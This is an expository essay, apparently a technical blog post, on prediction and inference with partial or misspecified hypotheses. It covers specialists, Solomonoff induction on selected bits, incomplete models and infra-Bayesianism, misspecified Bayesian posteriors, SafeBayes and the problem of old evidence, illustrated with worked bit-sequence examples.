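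"Every third bit is 0" is easy to express as a set of probability measures, like a composite hypothesis in classical statistics. The set contains every measure that makes a 0 certain at positions 3, 6, 9 and so on, whatever probabilities it gives to the remaining bits. A trader in logical induction can also leave the remaining bits open, by not trading on them. A single probability measure can't leave them open, because it has to give every bit some probability. Giving a bit a probability of 1/2 amounts to claiming that it behaves like a fair coin toss, and each such bit halves the measure's likelihood.

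A Bayesian event can leave some bits unspecified. For example, "every third bit is 0" is a set of records in which the other bits can be anything. But the event's posterior depends on a likelihood, which comes from averaging over measures that give every bit a probability. Suppose a Bayesian gives a prior of 1/2 to each of two measures. Under A, all even bits are 0 and the odd bits are fair tosses. Under B, all odd bits are 0 and the even bits are fair tosses. Every bit in the data turns out to be 0. "All even bits are 0" starts with a probability of 1/2 and is never contradicted, yet its probability alternates between 1/3 and 1/2 forever. This is because each odd bit halves A's likelihood and each even bit halves B's, so the two likelihoods are equal again after every even bit.

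### A mixture that never learns an easy pattern

The damage can be worse when one hypothesis is very good at the bits that another leaves to chance. Suppose that all even bits are 1, while the odd bits follow no rule that a computer could calculate. A mixture contains two hypotheses, each with a prior of 1/2:

- E gives every even bit a probability of 1 of being a 1, and treats every odd bit as a fair toss.
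- H gives every odd bit its correct value with probability 1. It is also right about most even bits, but after every four odd bits, at positions 8, 16, 24 and so on, it gives a probability of 0.9 to a 0.

By position 8, E has given four odd bits a probability of 1/2 each, so H has 16 times E's weight. The mixture therefore gives the correct bit a probability of (1 + 16 × 0.1)/17, or 0.153. H's bad prediction then cuts the ratio of its weight to E's to 1.6, but the next four odd bits multiply that ratio by 16 again.

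| Position | Weight of H relative to E | Mixture's probability for the correct bit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 0.153 |
| 16 | 25.6 | 0.134 |
| 24 | 41.0 | 0.121 |

The probability tends to 0.1. The mixture never converges to predicting 1s at these positions, although E assigned them probability 1 from the start.

This doesn't violate the regret bound for mixtures. For every eight bits of data, E's loss is four bits and H's is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, so H is the better predictor, and the mixture's total loss stays within one bit of H's. The bound doesn't prevent a hypothesis that is excellent on part of the data and mediocre on the rest from losing its weight in the mixture.

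A defender of Solomonoff induction might reply that this objection applies to Bayesian updating in general. For any prior P, there is a sequence whose even bits are all 1 and whose odd bits are always the ones to which P assigns the lower probability. If we mix P equally with a hypothesis that predicts every odd bit correctly and treats the even bits as fair coin tosses, the mixture's probability of a 1 at the even positions never approaches 1. If P is E, for example, that probability stays at 2/3.

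That is correct, but the complaint applies only when the true hypothesis has a prior of 0. Suppose the mixture also contained Z, which combines H's odd bits with E's even bits. Even with a prior of one in a million, Z would outweigh E and H together after six of H's bad predictions, and the mixture would then learn the pattern.

Solomonoff's own mixture contains neither H nor Z, because no program can calculate the odd bits. So if it does learn the even bits, that is because of which hypotheses it contains, not how it combines them, and adding an uncomputable hypothesis like H could stop it from learning them. Adding uncomputable traders to a logical inductor would not stop it from learning the even bits, because a trader that bets only on those bits loses nothing when another trader does well on the odd ones.

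### Specialists

A small change to Bayes' rule gives a mixture the same protection. *Using and combining predictors that specialize* (Freund, Schapire and colleagues, 1997) studies predictors that may abstain, called specialists. A specialist is awake when it makes a prediction and asleep when it doesn't. The algorithm averages the awake specialists' predictions in proportion to their weights. After the bit arrives, it applies Bayes' rule to the awake specialists only, keeping their total weight the same, and leaves the sleeping specialists' weights unchanged.

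Now suppose E makes no prediction for the odd bits. Only H predicts those bits, so they can't raise H's weight relative to E's. The two weights are still equal at position 8, where the correct bit gets a probability of 0.55. That probability rises to 0.918 at position 16 and 0.991 at position 24.

The algorithm can't lose more than one bit in total on the even positions, however long the record is. Whenever E is awake and right, the algorithm divides E's weight by the probability the mixture gave to the bit. E's weight starts at 1/2 and can't exceed 1, so the product of those probabilities can't fall below 1/2. This is a special case of a theorem by Freund and colleagues, which limits the mixture's loss when a specialist is awake and makes no assumption about where the data come from.

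On the twelve-bit record, "every third bit is 0" can be treated as a specialist that predicts only every third bit, alongside a fair-coin hypothesis that assigns a probability to every bit. If both start with weight 1/2, the specialist's weight is 0.941 after twelve bits. The unexpected 0 in thirteenth place does not change this weight, because the specialist makes no prediction there, and the probability of a 0 in fifteenth place is 0.971.

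Bayes' rule leaves a hypothesis's weight unchanged if the hypothesis gave the bit the same probability as the mixture did. Abstaining therefore has the same effect as copying the combined forecast of the awake specialists. So a specialist can be rewritten as a complete probability measure, but that measure depends on the rest of the pool.

Specialists can also greatly reduce computation. Suppose that each prediction may depend on the last k bits. There are 2^(2^k) complete rules, but only 2^(k+1) specialists that each predict one particular bit after one particular sequence of k bits. For k = 10, 2,048 specialists replace 2^1,024 rules, and Freund and colleagues obtain the same bound on the expected number of mistakes. For k = 2, three specialists are enough to continue the pattern 110: "after 11 comes 0", "after 10 comes 1" and "after 01 comes 1". The thirteenth bit counts against the second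 specialist and doesn't affect the other two.

The method has been useful for sorting news articles by subject. Each specialist is assigned a word or combination of words and makes predictions only when those words appear. But someone still has to divide the hypotheses into specialists. If E makes predictions on the odd bits, it loses its weight as before.

### Sub-patterns in Solomonoff induction

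Solomonoff's predictor has no specialists, and its main guarantee requires that a computable source produce the whole sequence. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, asked whether it can still learn a pattern that covers only some of the bits. In their example, the odd-numbered bits can be anything and each even-numbered bit copies the one before it, a pattern they say any child would soon notice.

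The answer depends on whether the universal semimeasure M is normalized, which had seldom mattered before. M loses some probability to programs that stop printing. Solomonoff preferred a normalized version, which divides the probabilities of 0 and 1 by their sum. On the original toy machine, this raises the probability of each as the first bit from 1/4 to 1/2.

The normalized predictor does learn such patterns. Suppose a computable rule either predicts the next bit or abstains, makes infinitely many predictions, and is never wrong. Lattimore and colleagues prove that the normalized probability of the bits it predicts tends to 1, however irregular the other bits are. They consider the programs that print the record so far and then break the rule. A computer can detect the first violation in a program's output and cut the output off there. This turns these programs into ones that print a finite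 string and stop, which account for a vanishing share of M's probability. The last step relies on a theorem by four other mathematicians that was unpublished at the time.

The result fails without normalization. Lattimore and colleagues construct a sequence of copied bits on which M's probability for the correct even bit does not converge to 1, because programs that print nothing more continue to account for a substantial share of the probability. The wrong bit still becomes far less probable than the right one, so always predicting the more probable bit will eventually be right every time.

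The theorem matters for supervised learning because a series of labelled examples can be written as one sequence in which pictures and labels alternate. There may be a simple rule for labelling pictures of letters even if no computer could simulate the process that produced the pictures. The normalized predictor can then learn the labels without learning to predict the pictures.

Lattimore and colleagues left open how quickly this happens, and what happens if the pattern is probabilistic, such as even bits that are 1 with probability 2/3. They suspected that the theorem fails for a rule that abstains by running forever, because then nobody can tell whether it is abstaining or still calculating.

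### Functions that allow several labels

Learning theorists have also studied labelling functions that are undefined on some inputs. *Realizable Learning is All You Need* (2021) describes a version in which an undefined label always counts as an error. In online learning, where examples arrive one at a time, an undefined input is one that can't occur if the function is true. In both cases, "undefined" is a strong claim rather than "no opinion". According to *Online Learning and Disambiguations of Partial Concept Classes* (2023), Alon, Hanneke, Holzman and Moran proved that the same measures of complexity determine whether a class is learnable, whether its functions are partly undefined or ordinary.

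A hypothesis can leave a label open if it is a function whose values are sets of labels, as in *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025). "Every third bit is 0" then gives the set {0} at every third position and {0, 1} at the remaining positions. Kosoy's example is a car. Its design and the laws of physics limit where it can be a moment later, but they don't determine what the driver will do. One could assign probabilities to the driver's choices, but it is unclear what those probabilities would mean if the driver's habits keep changing.

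The learner also predicts a set of labels. It makes a mistake if the set leaves out the label that occurs or includes one that the true hypothesis rules out. Without the second condition, a learner could avoid mistakes by always predicting the set of all labels.

This second kind of mistake is hard to learn from. Suppose there are n objects and n hypotheses, where hypothesis k is that object k always has the label 1 and the others can have either label. If the learner predicts {1} for an object and the label is 0, that eliminates only one hypothesis. If the learner predicts {0, 1} and the label is 1, the prediction may have been too cautious, but the learner can't tell from the label. Kosoy shows that a learner can be forced into n − 1 mistakes. With ordinary functions and two labels, a learner who follows the majority of the surviving hypotheses makes at most log₂ n mistakes, because each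 one eliminates at least half of those hypotheses. For 1,024 hypotheses, n − 1 is 1,023 and log₂ n is 10.

She also proves that for every class, the lowest number of mistakes a learner can guarantee over N rounds is bounded, grows roughly like √N, or grows in proportion to N. The √N case doesn't occur for classes of ordinary functions. All of this assumes that one of the hypotheses is true.

### Incomplete models

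Replacing sets of labels with sets of probability measures lets a hypothesis be both partial and probabilistic. Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, defines an incomplete model as a convex set of probability measures on endless sequences. A convex set contains every weighted average of any two of its members.

Several incomplete models can be true at once, since the measure that produced the data may belong to many sets. "Every third bit is 0" and "every even bit copies the one before it" can both be true, unlike two different complete measures, so their probabilities don't need to add up to 1. It is also easier for an incomplete model to be true. The set of all probability measures, for example, is true of any data, but it implies nothing about the data.

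Kosoy proves that for any list of incomplete models, even an infinite one, there is a forecaster whose forecasts converge, with probability 1, to every model on the list that is true. These forecasts cover later bits as well as the next one. In the example of copied bits, the forecaster eventually assigns a probability close to 1 that the two bits of a pair a thousand places ahead will be equal, even if it can't predict either bit. The theorem of Lattimore and colleagues covers only the second bit of such a pair, after the first has appeared.

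Her method adapts logical induction, with gamblers in place of traders. If a forecast falls outside an incomplete model, some bet has a positive average gain under every measure in the model. Suppose each observation is 0, 1 or 2, and the model is that each value always has a probability of at least 0.1. This would hold for any process observed through a sensor that reports a random value three times in ten. If the forecast gives 0 a probability of only 0.04, a gambler can pay 4 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the observation is 0, and gain at least 6 cents on average, whatever else is true of the process. Since the forecaster sets prices so that no gambler can make unlimited profits, it can't go on making such forecasts.

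When only the next observation matters, simple models such as the copied bits reduce to specialists. Incomplete models are more general than specialists because they can be limited to predicting a property of an observation, such as that it is odd, and not just to predicting at certain times.

This generality comes with a weaker kind of convergence than in Bayesian inference. A Bayesian who has learned the true measure can rely on forecasts of the whole future, while Kosoy's forecaster is reliable only over a stretch of the future chosen when the forecaster is constructed. Her theorem also gives no rate of convergence and doesn't consider how much computation the forecasts require.

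### Infra-Bayesianism

A set of measures doesn't give an action a single expected reward, so acting on an incomplete model requires a further rule. In infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, the rule is to find each plan's lowest expected reward across the measures in the set, then choose the plan for which this is highest. The set represents Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty that nobody has grounds to assign probabilities to.

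Updating then becomes harder. Suppose a woman holds a ticket that pays $1 if the second of two bits is 1. If the first bit is 1, she may exchange the ticket for 40 cents. Her hypothesis contains two measures, and the first bit is a fair toss under both.

| | Chance that the second bit is 1, after a 1 | Chance that the second bit is 1, after a 0 | Average if she keeps the ticket | Average if she exchanges it after a 1 |
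|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure A | 0.9 | 0 | $0.45 | $0.20 |
| Measure B | 0.2 | 1 | $0.60 | $0.70 |

Before the first bit, the worst case is 45 cents if she plans to keep the ticket and 20 cents if she plans to exchange it, so she plans to keep it. The first bit is a 1. If she conditionalizes each measure in the usual way, the worst case for keeping the ticket becomes 20 cents, under B, so she abandons her plan and exchanges the ticket for 40 cents, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

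*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) explains how the theory prevents this. Each member of the hypothesis pairs a measure with a number, the offset, which records the value of the possibilities that the evidence has ruled out. When the first bit is 1, B gets an offset of 50 cents, because under B she had an even chance of reaching a guaranteed dollar. A's offset is 0. Adding the offsets restores the original worst cases of 45 and 20 cents, and she keeps the ticket. If a hypothesis has only one member, the rule reduces to Bayes' theorem.

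The offset depends on the rewards, so two people who start with the same set of measures and see the same data can reach different hypotheses because they want different things. This may be acceptable in a theory of action, but it is odd in a theory of evidence.

Aryal and colleagues tested a small version of the theory on two simulated gambling machines. One machine pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%. In a risky world, the better machine can also produce a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian program assigns no probability to whether the world is risky, while the Bayesian programs start with a probability that it is. The table gives each program's median regret, which is the expected reward it lost compared with someone who knew the true world.

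| Share of worlds that are risky | Program | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 0.99 for risk | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 0.01 for risk | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 0.01 for risk | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian program avoids the disaster that a badly wrong prior causes, but it does no better than a Bayesian with the right prior, and in mostly safe worlds it does far worse. A regret of 39.6 comes from using the worse machine 99 times and losing 0.4 each time.

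Leaving a question open can also prevent learning. In another experiment by Aryal and colleagues, the only information is that one machine's chance of paying out stays between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other's between 0.4 and 0.8, though both chances may change at every step. The program always chooses the second machine, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4, and would keep choosing it however often the first one paid more. The researchers defend this choice because an adversary could be making the first machine look attractive, but if there is no adversary, the program fails to use good evidence.

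A program can learn in such settings if the sets are fixed and it only doesn't know which sets they are. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives an algorithm for some of these cases and proves an upper bound on its regret. But she measures regret against the reward that someone who knew the sets could guarantee, which may be much less than the reward the data would have allowed. Aryal and colleagues' program handles only small collections of hypotheses and only decisions without lasting consequences, and they report that its regret still grows in proportion to time.

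## When every hypothesis considered is false

Suppose the thirteenth bit had been a 1 and 110 kept repeating forever. A statistician considers only two hypotheses, independent tosses with θ = 1/2 and with θ = 2/3. Both are false because the bits are not independent tosses. Statisticians call a set of hypotheses misspecified if none of them is true.

Each cycle of 110 multiplies the odds for 2/3 by 4/3 × 4/3 × 2/3 = 32/27. The odds start even and reach about 163 to 1 after 90 bits, so the statistician's posterior for 2/3 is 0.994. Yet this hypothesis gives a probability of only 1/3 to the 0 that ends every cycle. It loses 0.585 bits on each 1 and 1.585 bits on each 0, an average of 0.918 bits per prediction. That is only slightly better than the fair coin, which loses 1 bit per prediction, while the program "write 110 over and over" loses nothing.

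### Where the posterior goes

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which PAC-Bayes bounds apply to weights on functions, can also measure how far a hypothesis is from the truth. If q is the true probability measure for an observation and p is the hypothesis,

D(q‖p) = Σ q(x) × log₂(q(x)/p(x)).

This divergence is the average extra loss, in bits, from predicting with p when the data come from q. If a coin is fair and we predict its tosses using θ = 2/3, the average loss is 1.085 bits per toss instead of 1, so the divergence is 0.085. If the coin has θ = 2/3 and we predict its tosses as if it were fair, the divergence is 0.082. Swapping p and q therefore changes the divergence, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

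For a long record, one divides the divergence by the number of bits. The true measure for the repeating 110 has zero loss, so each hypothesis's divergence per bit equals its loss per bit, which is 0.918 for θ = 2/3 and 1 for the fair coin.

The statistician Robert Berk studied what happens to a posterior under misspecification in 1966. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, summarize his result and later extensions of it. Under fairly mild conditions, the posterior of a hypothesis after n observations shrinks roughly like

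2^(−n(d − d*)),

where d is its divergence per observation and d* is the lowest in the set. The posterior therefore concentrates on the hypotheses nearest to the truth. In the example d − d* is 0.082, and 2^(−0.082 × 90) gives the odds of 163 to 1.

If two hypotheses are equally near the truth, the posterior may never settle. Suppose the coin is fair and the statistician considers only θ = 1/3 and θ = 2/3. Each 1 doubles the odds for 2/3 and each 0 halves them, so the odds depend only on the difference between the number of 1s and the number of 0s. After 100 tosses, there is a 37% chance that this difference is at least ten in either direction, which makes the odds at least 1,024 to 1 for one of the two false hypotheses. But the lead will keep switching between 1s and 0s, and the statistician will forever alternate between being nearly certain of one hypothesis and nearly certain of the other.

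A theorem of Doob's implies that, under suitable conditions, a Bayesian gives probability 1 to eventually learning the true hypothesis. The theorem assumes that the prior covers the truth. Gelman and Shalizi point out that a Bayesian whose prior leaves the truth out is just as confident, because she gives probability 0 to the data from which she would fail to learn it.

### The interpretive problem

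The posterior of 0.994 is also hard to interpret:

1. The posterior of a hypothesis is the statistician's degree of belief that it is true.
2. She knows that the bits are not independent tosses, so she knows that both hypotheses are false.
3. By the laws of probability, a hypothesis that she knows to be false has probability 0.
4. So 0.994 can't be her degree of belief that θ = 2/3 is true.

The philosopher Olav Vassend calls this the interpretive problem, and his *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference* (2018) uses examples to show that it is common in practice. Meteorologists relate the maximum wind speed of a tropical storm to its minimum pressure with a simple formula, derived from assumptions they know to be physically impossible. Linguists draw family trees in which one language splits instantly into two that never influence each other again. Applied strictly, the laws of probability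 would give every such formula and tree a prior of 0, which no data could raise.

Adding the hypothesis "none of the above" doesn't help, because a modeller who is sure that her model is an idealization would have to give that hypothesis nearly all the probability, and the hypothesis has no definite likelihood. Some psychologists and philosophers have suggested stating only the odds between models, without claiming that any is true, but Vassend asks what odds of 5 to 1 between two models could mean if the models are neither true nor false.

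Someone could instead give a probability to the statement "2/3 is the better of the two values". She can believe this without contradiction, but she can't apply Bayes' theorem to it, because the statement doesn't fix a probability for any record. Many different processes would make 2/3 the better value, and they would produce very different bits.

#### Belief about which hypothesis is closest

Vassend keeps the original hypotheses and changes what their probabilities mean. On his reading, the probability of θ = 2/3 is the probability that, of the hypotheses considered, it is the closest to the truth. Even if all of them are false, one is usually the closest, so the probabilities can add up to 1.

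Which hypothesis is closest to the truth depends on what the user wants. By Kullback-Leibler divergence, θ = 2/3 is closer than the fair coin. For someone who cares only about every third bit, the fair coin is closer, because it gives those 0s a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/3. Vassend's own example is choosing a straight line to approximate the relation between pressure and wind speed. An engineer designing a building to withstand storms wants the line with the smallest maximum error. If closeness were instead measured by a line's minimum error, any line that crossed the true curve would be perfect. Steep lines would then deserve more prior probability, because they are more likely to cross it.

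Bayesians usually keep goals out of probabilities and express them in a separate measure of how much each outcome is worth. Vassend accepts that his reading breaks down this separation and suspects that any solution to the problem will too.

A more serious difficulty is that Bayes' theorem may give the wrong answer to the new question. Suppose the statistician knows that the bits repeat either 110 or 10, and considers the two equally likely. Measured by divergence, θ = 2/3 is closest in the first case and θ = 1/2 in the second. Once she has seen 11, she can be certain that 2/3 is closest. But conditionalizing with the coins' likelihoods gives 2/3 a probability of only 0.64, which falls to 0.54 after the next bit. Vassend assigns the probability to θ itself and not to the statement that θ is closest, but this doesn't remove the mismatch. He allows that his reading may require a different updating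 rule, since the standard arguments for conditionalization assume the standard interpretation.

#### Belief under a supposition

Sprenger (2019), in *Conditional Degree of Belief and Bayesian Inference*, rejects the first premise in another way, by treating every probability in a Bayesian model as hypothetical. On this view, 0.994 is how strongly the statistician would believe in θ = 2/3 if she supposed that one of the two coins had produced the bits.

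People already judge a likelihood, the probability of some data under a hypothesis, by supposing that the hypothesis is true. For example, the chance of two sixes in two rolls of a fair die is 1/36, even if no perfectly fair die exists. Sprenger extends the supposition to the whole model, and so to priors and posteriors. Bayes' theorem then needs no change, because within the supposition one of the hypotheses is true. The 0.64 in the last example is the right answer to Sprenger's question, though not to Vassend's.

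Vassend argues that the two readings are equivalent. Someone who supposes something false has to imagine a world that differs from the real one, presumably the most similar world in which one of the hypotheses is true. That hypothesis can be defined as the one closest to the truth, so a ranking of worlds gives a ranking of hypotheses, and vice versa. Niiniluoto (2021) thinks this is basically right but that the technical details need correcting. Sprenger doesn't require any particular ranking and accepts that people may choose their priors in different ways once they have supposed the model.

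His reading causes a problem when the statistician has to act. After 90 bits, her model gives the next third bit a probability of 0.334 of being 0. If she adopts that probability as her own and sells a ticket on 0 for 34 cents, she will pay out a dollar every time. Sprenger compares a Bayesian model to an engineer's calculation of a cannonball's path without air resistance. The engineer corrects the result from experience, and the statistician should do the same. But he doesn't settle how to carry beliefs from a model to the world, which is what users of models most need to know. He replies that all modelling in science faces this question.

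#### Models to check and replace

Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi use models without trying to believe them. They distinguish the scientist from the Bayesian agent, an imaginary reasoner who is certain that one of the hypotheses is exactly true. The scientist, who lacks that certainty, uses the agent's calculations to find out what a model implies, then checks those implications against the data. In a blog post, Gelman (2007) wrote that he uses Bayesian inference for his uncertainty within a model but not between models.

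Their main tool is the posterior predictive check. A computer draws a value of θ from the posterior, uses it to simulate a new record of the same length, and repeats this many times. If the real record differs from the simulated ones in some important way, the model has failed.

The longest run of 1s in the repeating 110 is two. About 22% of the twelve-bit records simulated from the two-coin model also have no run longer than two, so the check does not reveal a problem at that length. With 90 bits, only about four simulated records in a million have no run of three 1s. The model has clearly failed, although nobody has yet proposed a better one. Its posterior of 0.994 for θ = 2/3 did not reveal the failure.

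Gelman and his colleagues worked this way when studying how income affects votes in American states. Their first model gave each state its own level of support for the Republicans but assumed that income had the same effect everywhere. It didn't fit graphs of the survey data. A model with a separate income effect for each state fitted better, and showed that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election that model failed too, and they expanded it again, without ever calculating the probability that a model was true.

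A posterior predictive check can detect only faults that affect the statistic it compares. If the statistician had compared the number of 1s instead of the longest run, the model would have passed every time, because exactly two-thirds of the bits are 1s. Some statisticians also doubt that these checks detect faults often enough to be useful. And the interpretive problem remains within the model, where each value of θ is as false as the model. Gelman and Shalizi answer that a prior is a testable assumption that stabilizes the estimates, and need not express belief. This explains why a statistician might use a prior, but not what the resulting probability of a particular θ means. A contributor to *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) reports that Gelman acknowledges that his philosophy is underdeveloped.

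### Good data that spoil a regression

The posterior may not even find the nearest hypothesis, although the replies so far depend on it doing so. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, give an example of this from regression that uses only standard models and priors.

A fair coin toss determines how each data point is generated. After heads, x is a random number between −1 and 1, and y is random noise with an average of 0. After tails, x and y are both 0. The best prediction of y is therefore always 0. The hypotheses are polynomial curves of degree 0 to 50, plus noise that has the same spread at every x. This assumption about the noise is false, because half the points have none. But the hypotheses include the flat line at 0, which is both the correct curve and the nearest hypothesis to the true distribution by Kullback-Leibler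 divergence. The simplest models, which contain this line, have a substantial prior.

With 100 points, the Bayesian average is a wiggly curve that predicts badly. In similar experiments with many independent inputs instead of powers of x, the posterior moved to increasingly complicated models as the data increased. The points at (0, 0), which lie exactly on the correct line, cause the problem. Without them, ordinary Bayesian inference does very well with the fifty or so noisy points that are left.

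This happens because a mixture of hypotheses can predict better than any of its members. In the fair-coin example, a mixture that gives equal weight to θ = 1/3 and θ = 2/3 assigns each toss the correct probability of 1/2, although each hypothesis alone loses 1.085 bits per toss. Likewise, many wiggly curves that all pass close to (0, 0) can form a mixture with little spread there and more elsewhere, as in the real data. The mixture gives the data a high probability, so Bayes' theorem gives more weight to the complicated models, even though the curves themselves are poor estimates of y.

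Grünwald and van Ommen fix this with a learning rate η, as in a Gibbs posterior. They raise each likelihood to the power η before multiplying it by the prior. Bayes' theorem is the case η = 1. For the two coins and 90 bits of repeating 110, a learning rate of 0.4 would reduce the odds from 163:1 to 7.7:1.

Their method, SafeBayes, chooses the rate from the data. For each candidate rate, it goes through the points in order and computes the average loss of predicting the next point with a single hypothesis drawn at random from the current posterior. It then picks the rate with the lowest total loss. The usual Bayesian way to choose such a quantity is to score the predictions of the whole mixture, but this leads to a rate near 1 and doesn't help, because those predictions already look good.

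With 100 data points, SafeBayes chose a learning rate of about 0.4, and its curve predicted well. Across the experiments, SafeBayes did much better than standard Bayesian inference when the model was wrong and hardly worse when the model was right. Cross-validation, which tests a model on data held back from fitting, and two common formulas for penalizing complicated models also had serious problems with these data.

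These results come from simulations, and Grünwald and van Ommen say that further study is needed to find out whether real data cause the same trouble. In one of their settings, with a single large model, the standard posterior eventually found the right answer, but only with far more data than a correct model would need. Lowering the rate is the right repair for someone who wants a good estimate of y, but someone who wants only to give the data a high probability should use the ordinary mixture.

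### Success without truth

Each theory has a standard of success that a false hypothesis can meet. The table applies these standards to the repeating 110, with a small set of candidates in each case.

| Type of hypothesis | Standard | Result while 110 repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Probability measure | Lowest divergence from the truth | Of the two coins, θ = 2/3, at 0.918 bits per bit |
| Labelling function | Lowest risk | Of "always 0" and "always 1", the second, which is wrong a third of the time |
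| Predictor in a mixture | Low regret | An equal mixture of the two coins loses 83.6 bits over 90 bits, against 82.6 for the better coin |
| Trader | No unlimited profit for any trader | At a constant price of 2/3 for "the next bit is 1", a trader that buys one share every time breaks even over each cycle |

All four standards depend on which candidates are considered. If a trader that buys only "the next third bit is 0" joins the market, it pays 33 cents and gains 67 cents in every cycle, so the price of 2/3 no longer meets the standard. If the class of functions includes the pattern 110, a risk of 1/3 is no longer the lowest.

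Agnostic bounds also assume independent examples, while the regret bound doesn't. A statistician can avoid all these substitutes for truth by claiming less. For example, the partial hypothesis "every third bit is 0" is true of the repeating sequence 110110..., though it leaves the other bits unspecified.

### Degrees of truth

In *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, the researcher Richard Ngo (2024) argues that truth comes in degrees, and that people should judge whole models by how true they are instead of giving probabilities to propositions that are simply true or false. General relativity conflicts with quantum mechanics, so it can't be entirely true, but he thinks it absurd to call it false. Newton's mechanics is further from the truth, and Aristotle's is further still.

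Ngo prefers models to propositions because logical inference doesn't preserve degrees of truth. "The Earth is a sphere" is mostly true, and every point on a sphere is exactly the same distance from its centre. Together, these imply that every point on the Earth's surface is the same distance from the Earth's centre, so there would be no mountains. Ngo therefore treats the claim about distances as exactly true of the spherical model, and asks separately how well the model as a whole fits the Earth. He would keep Bayesian inference for cases in which one hypothesis is exactly true and the others are all equally false.

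That description fits the usual interpretation of Bayesian inference but not its arithmetic. Bayes' theorem favours the coin hypothesis with the lower divergence even though both hypotheses are false.

Ngo admits that nobody can yet define degrees of truth, even in principle. Karl Popper tried to define them and failed. Machine learning researchers measure a model's loss, but the loss depends heavily on the test data. Ngo also suggests using the money a trader earns in logical induction as a measure, but that depends on the prices as well as the trader's accuracy.

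The writer John Wentworth objected that approximation is not partial truth. If a shop is 520 metres away and someone says 500, the error is 20 metres, and turning that into a degree of truth loses information. In the comments on *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, one reader argued that any formal model can be broken down into propositions, just as a program consists of bits, so the choice between models and propositions may matter less than Ngo thinks. Another proposed measuring how true a model is by how much noise one has to add to it to get the best predictions. For the original record with its unexpected thirteenth bit, the pattern 110 would need an exception rate of 1/13. This definition is clear, but it measures fit to one set of data, and on the first twelve bits alone the rate would have been 0.

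Saying that one false model is closer to the truth than another is easier to defend than saying how true either one is. Vassend (2016), in *Bayesian Statistical Inference and Approximate Truth*, concludes that Bayesian inference can accommodate the first kind of claim, but hardly the claim that a hypothesis is approximately true in an absolute sense. Even the comparison depends on what the model is for. In Ngo's example, a spherical model of the Earth is useful for astronomy and terrible for deciding where to ski.

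Degrees of truth could not replace probabilities. Before the first bit arrives, the statistician may know that neither coin hypothesis is true and still not know which is closer to the truth. However she measures closeness, she needs some way to express that uncertainty.

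## Evidence known before the hypothesis was thought of

Most of the calculations so far assume that somebody listed the hypotheses before the first bit arrived. But people often read the data first, for example 110110110110, and form a hypothesis only after noticing that 110 repeats. It is not obvious whether the twelve bits that suggested the hypothesis can also support it.

### The cost of a search

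A fair coin produces the record 110110110110 with probability 1/4,096, or 0.00024. For someone who wrote down "110 repeats" before the tosses, this is the p-value against a fair coin. But someone who was looking for any repeating pattern would have been equally impressed by 000000000000 or 010101010101. Two records have a period of one, two have a period of two, and six have a period of three, so ten have a period of three or less. A fair coin produces one of these ten with probability 10/4,096, or 0.0024, which is the p-value for someone who would have reported any of them.

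Searching more patterns raises the p-value further. There are 106 patterns with a period of six or less, which gives 0.026, and 232 with a period of seven or less, which gives 0.057, above the usual threshold of 0.05. If the period can be as long as twelve, every record matches some pattern and the p-value is 1. It is also 1 for the rule "write 110 four times, then write 0", if its inventor would have offered a similar rule for any other thirteen bits.

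People seldom know what they would have reported if the data had been different. Pre-specification, which means fixing the hypothesis and the test before seeing the data, removes the need to guess. E-values require it too. The likelihood ratio of 4,096 for "110 repeats" against the fair coin is an e-value only if somebody chose the pattern in advance. Someone who always waits for the record and then names a rule that produces it will get 4,096 every time, but an e-value must average at most 1 if the coin is fair. Dividing a stake equally among the ten patterns beforehand gives a valid e-value of about 410.

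We can also think of a search through eight patterns as using up three bits of evidence. Of the 4,096 possible twelve-bit sequences, eight repeat every three bits, including the two constant ones, so a fair coin produces one of them with probability 8/4,096, or 1/512. We get the same probability if we use the first three bits to choose the pattern and only the other nine to test it.

On this view, it doesn't matter in itself whether the data came before the hypothesis. The philosopher John Worrall argues that the real distinction is between ad hoc and non-ad hoc explanations, not between predicting facts and accommodating known ones. His example is Adams and Leverrier, who designed a theory to fit known irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. They already accepted a general theory, Newton's, and used the observations to deduce that there must be another planet. Similarly, someone who already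 has good reason to think that the bits repeat every three places can use the first three to deduce the pattern 110.

#### Held-out data

In supervised learning, a bound that holds for the whole class at once includes a term, ln |H|, that accounts for the search. Alternatively, the learner can set some examples aside, choose a function using the rest, and then check that function on the held-out examples.

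Suppose she chooses 110 using the first six bits and tests it on the last six. It makes no errors, and because she tests only one function, the bound on its true risk is ln(20)/6, or 0.499. This is worse than the 0.423 she would get by using all twelve bits and accounting for a class of eight functions. But the held-out bound doesn't depend on how many functions she considered, so it is the better of the two for any class of more than twenty. It also holds if she invents the class after looking at the first six bits.

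She can leave out the term ln 8 only if she tests a single function on the held-out bits. If she tests all eight on them and keeps the best, she must include the term again, and the bound rises to 0.846. As before, these figures assume independent examples.

In 1977 the statistician Mervyn Stone showed that, under certain conditions and with enough data, penalizing models for extra parameters in a common way selects the same model as testing each one on one held-out observation at a time.

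### Glymour's argument

Bayesians have a different difficulty, because conditionalizing on something a person already knows doesn't change their degrees of belief. The philosopher Clark Glymour turned this into an objection to Bayesianism in 1980. Garber (1983) quotes the objection and tries to answer it in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*.

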